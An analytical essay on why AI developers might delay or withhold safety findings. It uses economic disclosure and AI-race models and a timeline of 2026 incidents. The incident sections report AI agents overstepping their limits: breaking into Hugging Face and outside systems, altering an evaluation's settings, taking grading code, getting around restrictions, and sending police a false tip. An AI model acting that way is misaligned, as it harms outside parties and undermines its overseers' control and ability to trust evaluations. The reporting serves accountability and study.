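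Suppose five developers have each tested a new model, and their results make the companies worth $36, $38, $40, $42 and $44 billion. Each company knows its own value, while investors know the five values but not which company has which. If all five keep quiet, investors value each at the average, $40 billion, so the two best companies publish. Investors can now work out that a silent company is worth $36, $38 or $40 billion. They value it at $38 billion, so the $40 billion company publishes too. The remaining two are worth $37 billion on average, so the better one publishes. Investors then know that the last silent company is worth $36 billion, just as if it had published.

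If AI developers behaved like this, nobody would need to force them to disclose anything, but the argument depends on several assumptions. Investors have to know that every company has a result and understand what silence implies. They must be able to check whatever a company publishes, so that it can hide a result but can't fake one. Publishing has to be free. Every company has to care about its current share price, and everyone has to agree on which results are good news.

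Each of these assumptions can fail for an AI developer. Outsiders usually can't rerun a test on an unreleased model, so they may mistake an easy test for a hard one. A privately held developer has no daily share price, so investors' suspicions do it little financial harm until it next raises money or its staff sell shares. In the payment example, the developer sells a 5% stake in week eight, so investors' suspicions would hardly matter in week three but would matter a great deal in week eight.

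### When outsiders don't know whether there is a finding

A silent developer may have nothing to report. It might not have run the test, or might still be working out what a strange log entry means. Ronald Dye modeled this uncertainty in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), and Jung and Kwon extended the model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). In these models, companies publish good news and withhold bad news, so investors can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or no news.

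A simple version of the model shows how much a company can hide. Let x be the company's value once a finding is public, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A company without a finding is worth 1/2 on average. Outsiders think there is a probability q that the company has a finding. Suppose the company hides any finding that would make x less than a threshold t.

Outsiders who hear nothing have two possibilities to consider. With probability 1 − q, the company has no finding and is worth 1/2 on average. With probability q × t, it has a finding below the threshold and is worth t/2 on average. A silent company is therefore worth

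[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt].

At the threshold, the company gets the same price whether it publishes or keeps quiet, so this expression must equal t. Multiplying out gives

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q.

At q = 0.5, t is about 0.41, so a company hides the worst 41% of possible findings. At q = 0.9, t is about 0.24.

In the payment example, 0 on the scale stands for $36 billion and 1 for $44 billion. The investors who bought the 5% stake suspected nothing, so they paid as if the company were worth $40 billion and overpaid by $200 million. Investors who reason as they do in the model would lose less, but the developer would still keep quiet, because the payment flaw is the worst possible finding.

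| Chance that the developer has a finding, in investors' eyes | Share of possible findings it hides | Value of a silent developer | Overpayment for the 5% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | $39.3 billion | $166 million |
| 90% | 24% | $37.9 billion | $96 million |
| 99% | 9% | $36.7 billion | $36 million |

A developer can therefore hide less when outsiders know that it has tested its model. If it has already run a test and announces only that it did so, the result doesn't change, but q might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. A notice that an outside review took place, even without the findings, would help in the same way.

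Running more tests has a different effect from announcing them. If the proportion of developers with a finding actually rises from 50% to 90%, each developer hides a smaller range of results, but more developers have something to hide. The proportion of all developers hiding a finding therefore barely changes, from 21% to 22%. Investors become much more suspicious because the chance that a silent developer is hiding something rises from 29% to 68%.

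The formula also suggests that an unexpected incident is easier to hide than a poor score on a standard test. Until researchers reported it in September 2026, hardly anyone would have thought to ask whether AI agents had been posting on a disused German wiki. As q approaches zero, t approaches 0.5, so a developer can hide anything worse than average. A list of standard tests for every developer to run would do little about such findings.

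The assumption that all values are equally likely is convenient but unrealistic, since most findings are probably minor and a few are terrible. A different assumption would change the percentages, but a company that withheld bad news could still be mistaken for one that had none.

### When publishing is costly

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) again assumes that investors know the company has a finding, but adds a cost of publishing it. This cost must come from publication itself, such as from handing a technique to competitors. It doesn't include the damage done by the bad result, which is already part of x.

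In a simple model, companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing a finding costs c. If companies worth less than t hide their findings, silent companies are worth t/2 on average. A company at the threshold does equally well by publishing, which gets it t − c, or by keeping quiet, which gets it t/2, so t = 2c. A cost of 0.1 lets companies hide the worst fifth of findings, and at a cost of 0.5 no company gains by publishing.

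In the payment example, publishing the training method would cost the developer $30 million in lost lead. That cost justifies hiding less than 1% of findings when they can move the company's value anywhere within a range of $8 billion, but 60% when the range is only $100 million. Competitive costs of this size can therefore explain a lot of silence about modest results but very little silence about disasters.

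A developer may also keep quiet about a safety finding because the details would help criminals. Investors who believe this is the reason will be less suspicious of its silence, whether or not they are right, until someone they trust has seen the finding.

### When the audience is too trusting

The unraveling argument assumes that investors reason correctly about silence, but real people often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2015). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or send a blank message. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more when the guess was high. If both had followed the unraveling argument, a blank message would have meant a 1. Instead, the first players often hid low numbers, and the second players guessed too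 high when they saw a blank.

The size of the mistake depends on which numbers people hide. If they hide only 1s and 2s, the average hidden number is 1.5, but a player who infers nothing from the blank will guess 3. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

In Dye's model, a company can hide much more if some investors are naive. Suppose half of the investors infer nothing from silence and value a silent company at 0.5, the other half reason correctly, and the price is the average of what the two groups would pay. At q = 0.9, the company can hide 38% of possible findings, compared with 24% if all investors reason correctly. At q = 1, when everyone knows that it has a finding, it can still hide the worst third.

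Professional investors probably reason better about a missing test result than shop owners who use the model to do their accounts. The players in the experiment also knew that a number existed and that the other player could have shown it to them. The public usually doesn't know that a safety finding exists or that the company could have disclosed it.

### Waiting for someone else's bad news

A company also chooses when to publish. Earnings warnings from companies in the same industry tend to come out close together, while good news shows no such pattern. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) explains this with a model. As in Dye's model, investors don't know whether a manager has learned anything, but they also expect public news about the whole market, which will change what they think of silent companies.

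A developer whose finding makes it worth $38.5 billion keeps quiet when investors value silent developers at $39.3 billion. If a competitor's model then breaks into a bank, and investors lower their estimate for every silent developer to $37.5 billion, the first developer gains $1 billion by publishing, because its news is better than investors now suspect.

A developer with fairly good results may still wait if public news is coming. Suppose publishing its finding today would raise its value by $0.2 billion, to $39.5 billion. A government report next month is equally likely to raise a silent developer's value to $41 billion or lower it to $37.5 billion. If the report is good, the developer stays silent and is worth $41 billion. If it is bad, the developer publishes and is worth $39.5 billion. If it waits, then, its value after the report will average $40.25 billion. If it publishes now,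 it gives up the chance of reaching $41 billion, because it can't take the finding back. In the full model, investors allow for this behaviour, but companies still delay, and there can be a period before the public news when no company publishes.

Peter DeMarzo of Stanford GSB (2012) adds that a company reporting problems in a bad period can blame outside events. Waiting too long hurts the company, because investors grow more suspicious as time passes without good news. OpenAI published six more misalignment cases together in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki episode had damaged its reputation. The timing fits the model, but the company was also setting up a new reporting process, which would tend to produce a batch of old cases anyway.

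### Do managers really delay bad news?

The evidence comes mostly from ordinary financial news and is mostly indirect, because researchers rarely know when a manager learned something. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) looked for signs of delay in share prices. If managers release good news as it arrives but hold back bad news until it passes some threshold, investors will already know most of the good news when the company formally announces it, while the bad news will come as a larger shock. Shares might rise 2% on a good announcement and fall 5% on a bad one, even if the underlying news was equally important.

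Kothari and colleagues found that asymmetry and concluded that managers delay bad news on average. *The Effect of News*, an unsigned review of the study, describes how they measured the way share prices reacted to dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, and tested four competing explanations. The asymmetry shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule from 2000 that stops companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. Part of the original asymmetry may therefore have come from good news leaking early, which would produce the same pattern even if managers didn't delay bad news.

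Changes to announcement dates are easier to observe. *More On The Bad News Delay* (Swedroe, 2016) summarises research by Joshua Livnat and Li Zhang on companies that moved an announced earnings date, using data from 2006 to 2013. Companies that postponed had returns of −1.77% from two days after the change to one day after the results, a loss of about $700 million for a company worth $40 billion. Their results also tended to be worse than expected, while those of companies that brought the date forward tended to be better. A company might postpone to raise money before its share price falls, as the developer in the payment example did.

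Investors can react even more strongly when a company misses its earnings date altogether. Rice Business describes research on late earnings announcements that compared each company's return with the return investors would normally expect given the market's performance. Companies that blamed a specific accounting issue did 8.15% worse than expected on average, and those that said their accounts weren't finished did 7.04% worse.

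In both cases investors knew when to expect the news, which is close to what Grossman and Milgrom assumed. Most safety findings have no expected date. If a developer finds a flaw in March and says nothing until June, nobody outside the company has a reason in April to think a disclosure is overdue.

### When danger is good for business

The unraveling argument assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as bad news. A dangerous-capability result may worry customers, who could lose access to the model, but investors may take it as proof that the developer is ahead of its competitors.

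In a variant of the payment example, restricting the model would lower the developer's value by $4 billion, but a reputation for having the most capable model would raise it by $2 billion. The developer would lose $2 billion by publishing the finding, so it keeps quiet. Three months later it has better safeguards, and restrictions would cost it only $500 million, so it would gain $1.5 billion by publishing the same finding. It would then want everyone to hear about the danger, and it might be tempted to exaggerate.

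This motive is much weaker when a safeguard doesn't work, because that makes the developer look careless without making its model look powerful. Developers should therefore be more willing to publicise dangerous abilities than weak safeguards. Anthropic's statement that Mythos was too powerful for a full release fits this prediction, but an honest developer with a dangerous model would have said much the same. Outsiders can judge between the two explanations only by testing the model or checking the flaws it has found.

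A developer might also exaggerate to influence governments. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several competitors soon agreed. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Even when a leading developer has good evidence of danger, people may doubt its warning because the rules it asks for might also keep out its competitors.

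### Would a competitor believe a warning?

Other developers have the same doubts. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, considers two labs that each have a private way of detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A lab that receives a warning may suspect that the sender is exaggerating to slow it down.

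This suspicion can determine whether a competitor acts on a warning. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that 20 labs out of 100 have a genuine warning and report it, and half of the other 80 make one up. A competitor then hears 60 warnings, of which only a third are true. If acting on a warning costs $100 million and saves $200 million when the danger is real, the expected saving is about $67 million, which is less than the cost, so the competitor does nothing. If only one in twenty of the other labs makes up a warning, 20 of the 24 warnings are true. The expected saving rises to about $167 million, and the competitor acts.

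In the ICML model, a lab that selects its evidence to make a danger look worse can damage trust in all the evidence labs share. Warnings are most credible when the lab receiving them is close to verifying the evidence for itself. But the lab furthest ahead will often be first to see a new danger, and its competitors may have no model capable enough to check the result.

Even a believable warning may not be enough to make labs act. The same paper describes a hysteresis trap, in which labs refuse to act until the evidence of risk is extremely strong, for fear of losing their place in the race. Even compelling evidence can then fall short of what either lab requires.

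### Would competitors slow down if they believed it?

Some developers may already think the race is a bad bet and continue anyway. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

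A firm may race despite the danger because staying out doesn't protect it from a catastrophe. In a much simpler example than the paper's, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and winning safely is worth 60. Two firms are already racing, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. A third firm expects to lose 30 if it stays out. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 32%, but the firm gets a one-third share of the 68% chance of a safe win. Its expected loss falls to 18.4 (32 − 13.6), so it joins.

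Now suppose a new safety finding convinces everyone that both risks are 20 percentage points higher. Staying out is worth −50 and joining is worth −52 + 9.6 = −42.4, so the firm still joins. Publishing the finding doesn't stop anyone in this example, because no firm was racing because it was unaware of the risks.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* uses the model to explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on AI. A rule that slows every firm down can make each of them better off, so these warnings can be both sincere and self-interested. They also don't have to rest on private evidence, since the argument works even if every firm knows the same facts.

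*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the effect of a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows everyone the danger. In the model, such a disaster does little to slow the race unless governments respond by changing the rewards, for example by making developers liable for harm. It can even speed up the race if labs think their own chances are better than their rivals'.

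*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a more hopeful conclusion because it models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of that research. Both firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high enough. In between, either outcome can last. A finding that convinced both firms that the danger was high could therefore slow them down, provided that each could see what the other was doing.

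Secrecy weakens this restraint. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys the technology. Suppose two firms have agreed to advance at half of full speed, but one secretly races at full speed for six months before the other can respond. It gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. If the delay were a year, the lead would be six months. Their model also assumes that hidden technology creates no danger until the firm deploys it, which is too optimistic, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

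*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs that get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. A common rule on how much each lab spends on research would stretch that period to 69 months. The labs would slow to the same pace without the rule if they all immediately published their findings about capabilities, because none of them could get ahead. These figures are illustrative and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Publishing those findings would also give away a lab's technical lead, so a lab that published alone would lose its lead while its competitors kept their secrets.

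More openness between labs isn't always better, though. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines two firms that can stop developing a dangerous technology but aren't sure whether the other is rational enough to stop too. If a firm would quickly learn that its competitor had stopped, it loses little by waiting for that news before stopping itself. But if both firms wait, neither stops. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore make an early stop harder to achieve, until detection becomes so fast that neither firm gains by waiting.

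## What is known about AI developers holding findings back?

Economic models can show that a developer would gain by keeping quiet, but not that any developer has done so. Evidence is hard to collect because nobody outside a company can count the findings it has kept hidden. Outsiders rely on findings that came out late, what staff say about their employers, and reports by reviewers a company has let in. This evidence shows fairly clearly that developers can be slow to notice what their AI models have done, but there is much less evidence that they hold findings back for gain.

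### Four ways to keep a risk out of sight

Ezell and Bucknall describe four ways a firm can manage information about the risks of its products. It can influence what research people do and how they do it, control who sees the results inside and outside the company, shape how much people trust the evidence, and avoid acknowledging the risk.

In the payment example, the developer could skip testing its model on payment software, or run the test and show the result only to a few executives. It could also publish the result but call the test unrealistic, or file the flaw as an ordinary software bug so that nobody has to treat it as a danger. A rule that only required companies to disclose their results wouldn't affect a developer that never ran the test. Ezell and Bucknall's seven groups of remedies include mandatory experiments, protection for people who report risks, and limits on confidentiality.

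The four practices come from older industries, so they are a guide to what to look for in AI companies, not proof that AI companies use them.

### Safety research that stays inside the labs

Direct testimony about unpublished safety research comes from a few people, most of them anonymous. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. Around the same time, an outside researcher asked current and former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic how publication worked. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said approval to publish had become harder to get over several years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee recalled that OpenAI's Superalignment team could mostly publish what it liked, but the company has since disbanded that team.

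A senior researcher at Anthropic said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though some work stayed internal. A second gave a similar answer in 2025, saying that staff were largely free to publish but weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

Many findings go unpublished for the innocent reason that a paper can take weeks to write and the results are too small to be worth it. Publishing others would help people break a model's safeguards. The researcher who collected these accounts thought that ordinary reasons probably explained most of the unpublished work. The researcher was confident that labs keep some safety research internal, but much less confident about why.

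The Financial Times report on Google DeepMind is firmer evidence because it describes rules and not just impressions. Besides the six-month embargo on some papers, researchers had to convince several staff members before publishing. Self-driving cars provide a precedent. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

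Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of the papers as work on safety or reliability, 383 of them from the companies. They also searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, and found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with these. They suspect a commercial motive, since companies hold the usage logs and incident reports that such research needs, and could lose customers by publishing what they find there.

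But the figure for universities, which have no product to protect, was only 6%. Academics might study these subjects more if companies gave them the data, in which case corporate secrecy would help explain both figures. Or neither group may find the subjects very attractive. The count can't distinguish between these explanations, and it leaves out system cards, where companies report many of their safety findings. It is therefore weak evidence that anyone withheld findings.

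AI developers sometimes publish system cards, which report a model's safety tests, late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Neither case is known to have involved a bad result, and the companies may have just treated the paperwork as a low priority.

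A clearer case of deliberate silence came in June 2026, though it involved a limit on a model rather than a danger. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had covertly limited how far people could use the new model for AI research. The company dropped the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Someone who tested the model before then could have mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability.

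### Who knew what in 2026, and when?

A series of incidents in 2026 provides better evidence, because at least some of the dates are public.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When affected parties heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 9–13 | Warning signs in late May; connected to its own agents on July 20 | Hugging Face detected it independently; date of first contact from OpenAI unknown | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
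| OpenAI agents interfere with the company's own research systems | July 19 | Unknown | No outside party known | By November; exact date unknown |
| OpenAI agents post on a dormant German wiki | Unknown | Weeks before the story came out, according to Reuters | Unknown | September 4, from outside researchers |
| Claude models get into the systems of three organisations | April onwards | July 23–24 | July 27, though Anthropic could reach only two of them at first | July 30 |
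| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gets into another outside system | January | August | By September 9; exact date unknown | September 9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 affects real people and organisations during a UK government test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August 4, from the UK AI Security Institute |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

The dates of the attack on Hugging Face come from Hugging Face itself, as Fortune (2026) noted in late July. OpenAI had not yet supplied several of its own dates at that point. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, so it had probably been going on for some time before an OpenAI team noticed it in late May. In a July 28 update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services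 during the attack, and that models had got into a few more accounts in other tests. The company said it was notifying the services' owners but didn't say when it had reached each one.

On July 19, six days after the Hugging Face attack ended, five agents got into OpenAI's own research machines, altered an evaluation's settings and took private grading code, according to the company's later account. OpenAI had not yet connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. California has since sued the company over that attack.

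Anthropic learned of its first three incidents by searching old records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, begun on July 23 in response to OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. In one incident, a Claude model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

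Anthropic hurried its search for incidents so that it could disclose quickly, and it missed one. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found this fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. People didn't read most of them. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude itself reviewed those.

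Anthropic also gives July 23 as the date it learned of the problem. The company said that neither it nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had known that the test machines were connected to the internet. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a follow-up letter whether anyone at either company had seen unusual activity before July 23. The office noted that Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed this question.

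Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. That timing fits the theory that companies release bad news together, with Anthropic holding its news back until a competitor's was worse. It also fits Anthropic reading about a competitor's accident and then checking its own records. If Anthropic knew nothing before July 23, the second explanation is right.

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents also changed. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems. It said the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. By September, Anthropic was calling the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, and said that Claude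 had never tried to hide evidence of them. A developer's interpretation could easily change this way during an honest investigation. But the mildest interpretation accompanied the original news, and people who read only the July announcement would have come away with it.

In the UK case, the tester disclosed the incident before the developer did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published the assessment on October 23, 80 days after the institute's report.

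The false tip did the least damage, but its dates are the most complete. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form saying it might have information about one of them. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing the local broadcaster 6abc, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28. Police told the Associated Press that they learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent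 Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

### What outside reviewers were able to see

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In its August 2026 report, it judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. Three METR researchers read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to be very dangerous. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

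The withheld examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they were right, the public version gave readers too favourable a picture of that monitoring. This is some of the most direct evidence that a frontier developer's unpublished material can look worse than what it publishes. It doesn't show why Anthropic left the examples out. An account of how monitoring failed is embarrassing, but it could also help someone evade it in future.

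Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. After the company commented, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes that did not alter their conclusions.

According to Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. It also gave them company hardware and workspace, and kept no right to veto their risk analysis. The next month, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on extensive access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated reason, included in the report, was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions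 and to state where they depended on redacted material.

The company's reason is plausible, since the assessment was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and competitors would like to know how Anthropic does it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers who can't see the missing evidence can't tell which purpose mattered more. A heavily redacted report may come from a more open company than a report with no redactions, because outside reviewers who are given more access will see more that the company doesn't want to publish.

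The access brought out one disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to be much of a check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to give up the audit. METR's criticisms of Anthropic show that it is willing to publish unwelcome conclusions, but they don't resolve the problem of authority,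 because both organisations know that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access after a review it disliked.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that all three worked on safety and had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. An OpenAI spokesperson said that an internal investigation had confirmed the violations and that the researchers had broken "the trust essential to our work". The company told CBS News it had found a pattern of misconduct.

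Riley's report includes no reply from the researchers. Nobody had publicly named them or the outside organisation, and OpenAI had not said what kind of information they shared.

An earlier case shows how much the missing account could matter. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he lost his job after sharing a safety document with outside researchers, which could be the same act that OpenAI considered a leak.

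If the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 gave outsiders a safety finding that the company was refusing to publish, their dismissal would be strong evidence that it suppresses such findings. The dismissal would have little to do with safety findings if they shared a training method instead. In either case, their former colleagues now know that raising a concern outside the company without permission can get them fired.

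### Bad news that developers published anyway

Developers also publish a lot that makes them look bad. The organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had not noticed the intrusions, and the Philadelphia police had not noticed the false tip, so the company might have been able to say nothing without being found out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip, also covers cases in which Claude ran commands on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data. Some of these cases involved US government websites. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, which then told AI firms to secure their systems, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but this is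 hard to check because it didn't name the organisations involved.

Anthropic's researchers also publish unflattering experiments. The company's alignment blog has case studies of AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary on the August report, still credits the company with disclosing alarming facts it could have left out. These included agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

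OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack contained evidence that OpenAI's training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Two independent research firms published their own reports the same day. Forlini (2026) found that the company had still left some things undisclosed (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

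Other companies have also given reviewers access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at whether AI agents used inside these companies could go rogue. METR said that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) published its judgement that an earlier Anthropic risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. It then published an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make.

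Some disclosures are weaker evidence of openness because they also advertise the product. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of a model called Astra after tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) described the model as having crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The pause presumably had some downside for the company, but investors also learned from the announcement that OpenAI had an exceptionally capable model.

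OpenAI's decision in November to publish its record of pretraining loss is open to the same doubt. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so the rate at which it falls over several years shows how fast a company's models are improving. METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Governments and competitors would want to know that, and OpenAI could have kept it secret. But OpenAI needs investors, and rapid progress is good news for them to hear.

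The case studies and the admissions about training are therefore better evidence of candour than the announcements about powerful models. But outsiders still can't tell from them how much remains unpublished. A company that has released 40 unfavourable findings might have 50 in total, or 400.

### What can a delay reveal about motive?

A delay can be divided into the time before anyone noticed the problem and the time after. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip, nine more to tell the police and another two to tell the public. The police were right that 81 days was a long wait, but for most of it the company apparently didn't know about the problem. The fourth intrusion went unnoticed for at least six months. Delays in noticing are evidence of poor monitoring. They could reflect a motive only if the company had avoided looking on purpose, and the evidence for that would be in its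 decisions about what to monitor.

The time between noticing a problem and publishing it can reveal more, but careful companies also need some of that time. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists the corrections that followed the first accounts of the attack. Hugging Face had to revise its statement of how long the attack lasted and its description of the datasets, and on July 30 it corrected what it had said about other organisations' involvement. If companies are expected to give complete accounts within days, some of those accounts will be wrong. Anthropic's search in July was also hurried, and it missed the fourth incident as a result.

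A delay by itself is weak evidence that a company is stalling for profit. Suppose that 30 out of 100 companies with a bad finding would stall for profit, and that 80% of these take more than a month to publish. The other 70 are honest, but half of them also take more than a month because investigations are slow. Of the 59 late companies, 24 are stalling, so learning that a company was late raises the chance that it was stalling from 30% to only about 41%.

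Better evidence would be behavior that is rare among honest companies, such as publishing good results within days but taking months over bad ones that were no harder to confirm, or a manager telling staff to wait until a share sale had closed. No evidence that clear has come out about a safety finding. The wiki episode comes closest. If the Reuters report is right, OpenAI's leaders deliberately delayed that news, though perhaps to avoid a second scandal and not for money.

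## When does the public gain from delay?

In the payment example, publishing the flaw in week one would help thieves, because the shops can't install a repair until week six. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, which defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it.

Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by how much is disclosed. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details others can work out, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Drawing attention to something already public can also be a hazard, called an attention hazard, because it shows attackers where to look. In the payment case, working attack code would be a data hazard, and a hint that the flaw lies in how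 the software handles refunds would be an idea hazard.

A company could call almost any embarrassing finding hazardous, so that label alone doesn't justify withholding it. Delay helps the public only if attackers could use the information and defenders will be better prepared later. Attackers can do little with the news that a model invents historical data, for example. If nobody is working on a defence against a dangerous ability, delay only postpones the harm.

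### How long should a software maker get?

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who reports a software flaw sets a date for publishing the details. By then the software's maker should have sent users a fix. Once the details are public, users can see why the fix matters and other researchers can check that it works.

The date matters because the maker bears only part of the harm. Suppose a flaw costs customers $10 million a week but costs the maker only $1 million in lost business. Extra engineers could finish the patch a week earlier for $3 million. Customers would save $10 million, but the maker would lose $2 million overall, so it doesn't hire them. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled this problem in 2008 and found that a maker typically releases its patch later than is best for society, which a shorter deadline can correct.

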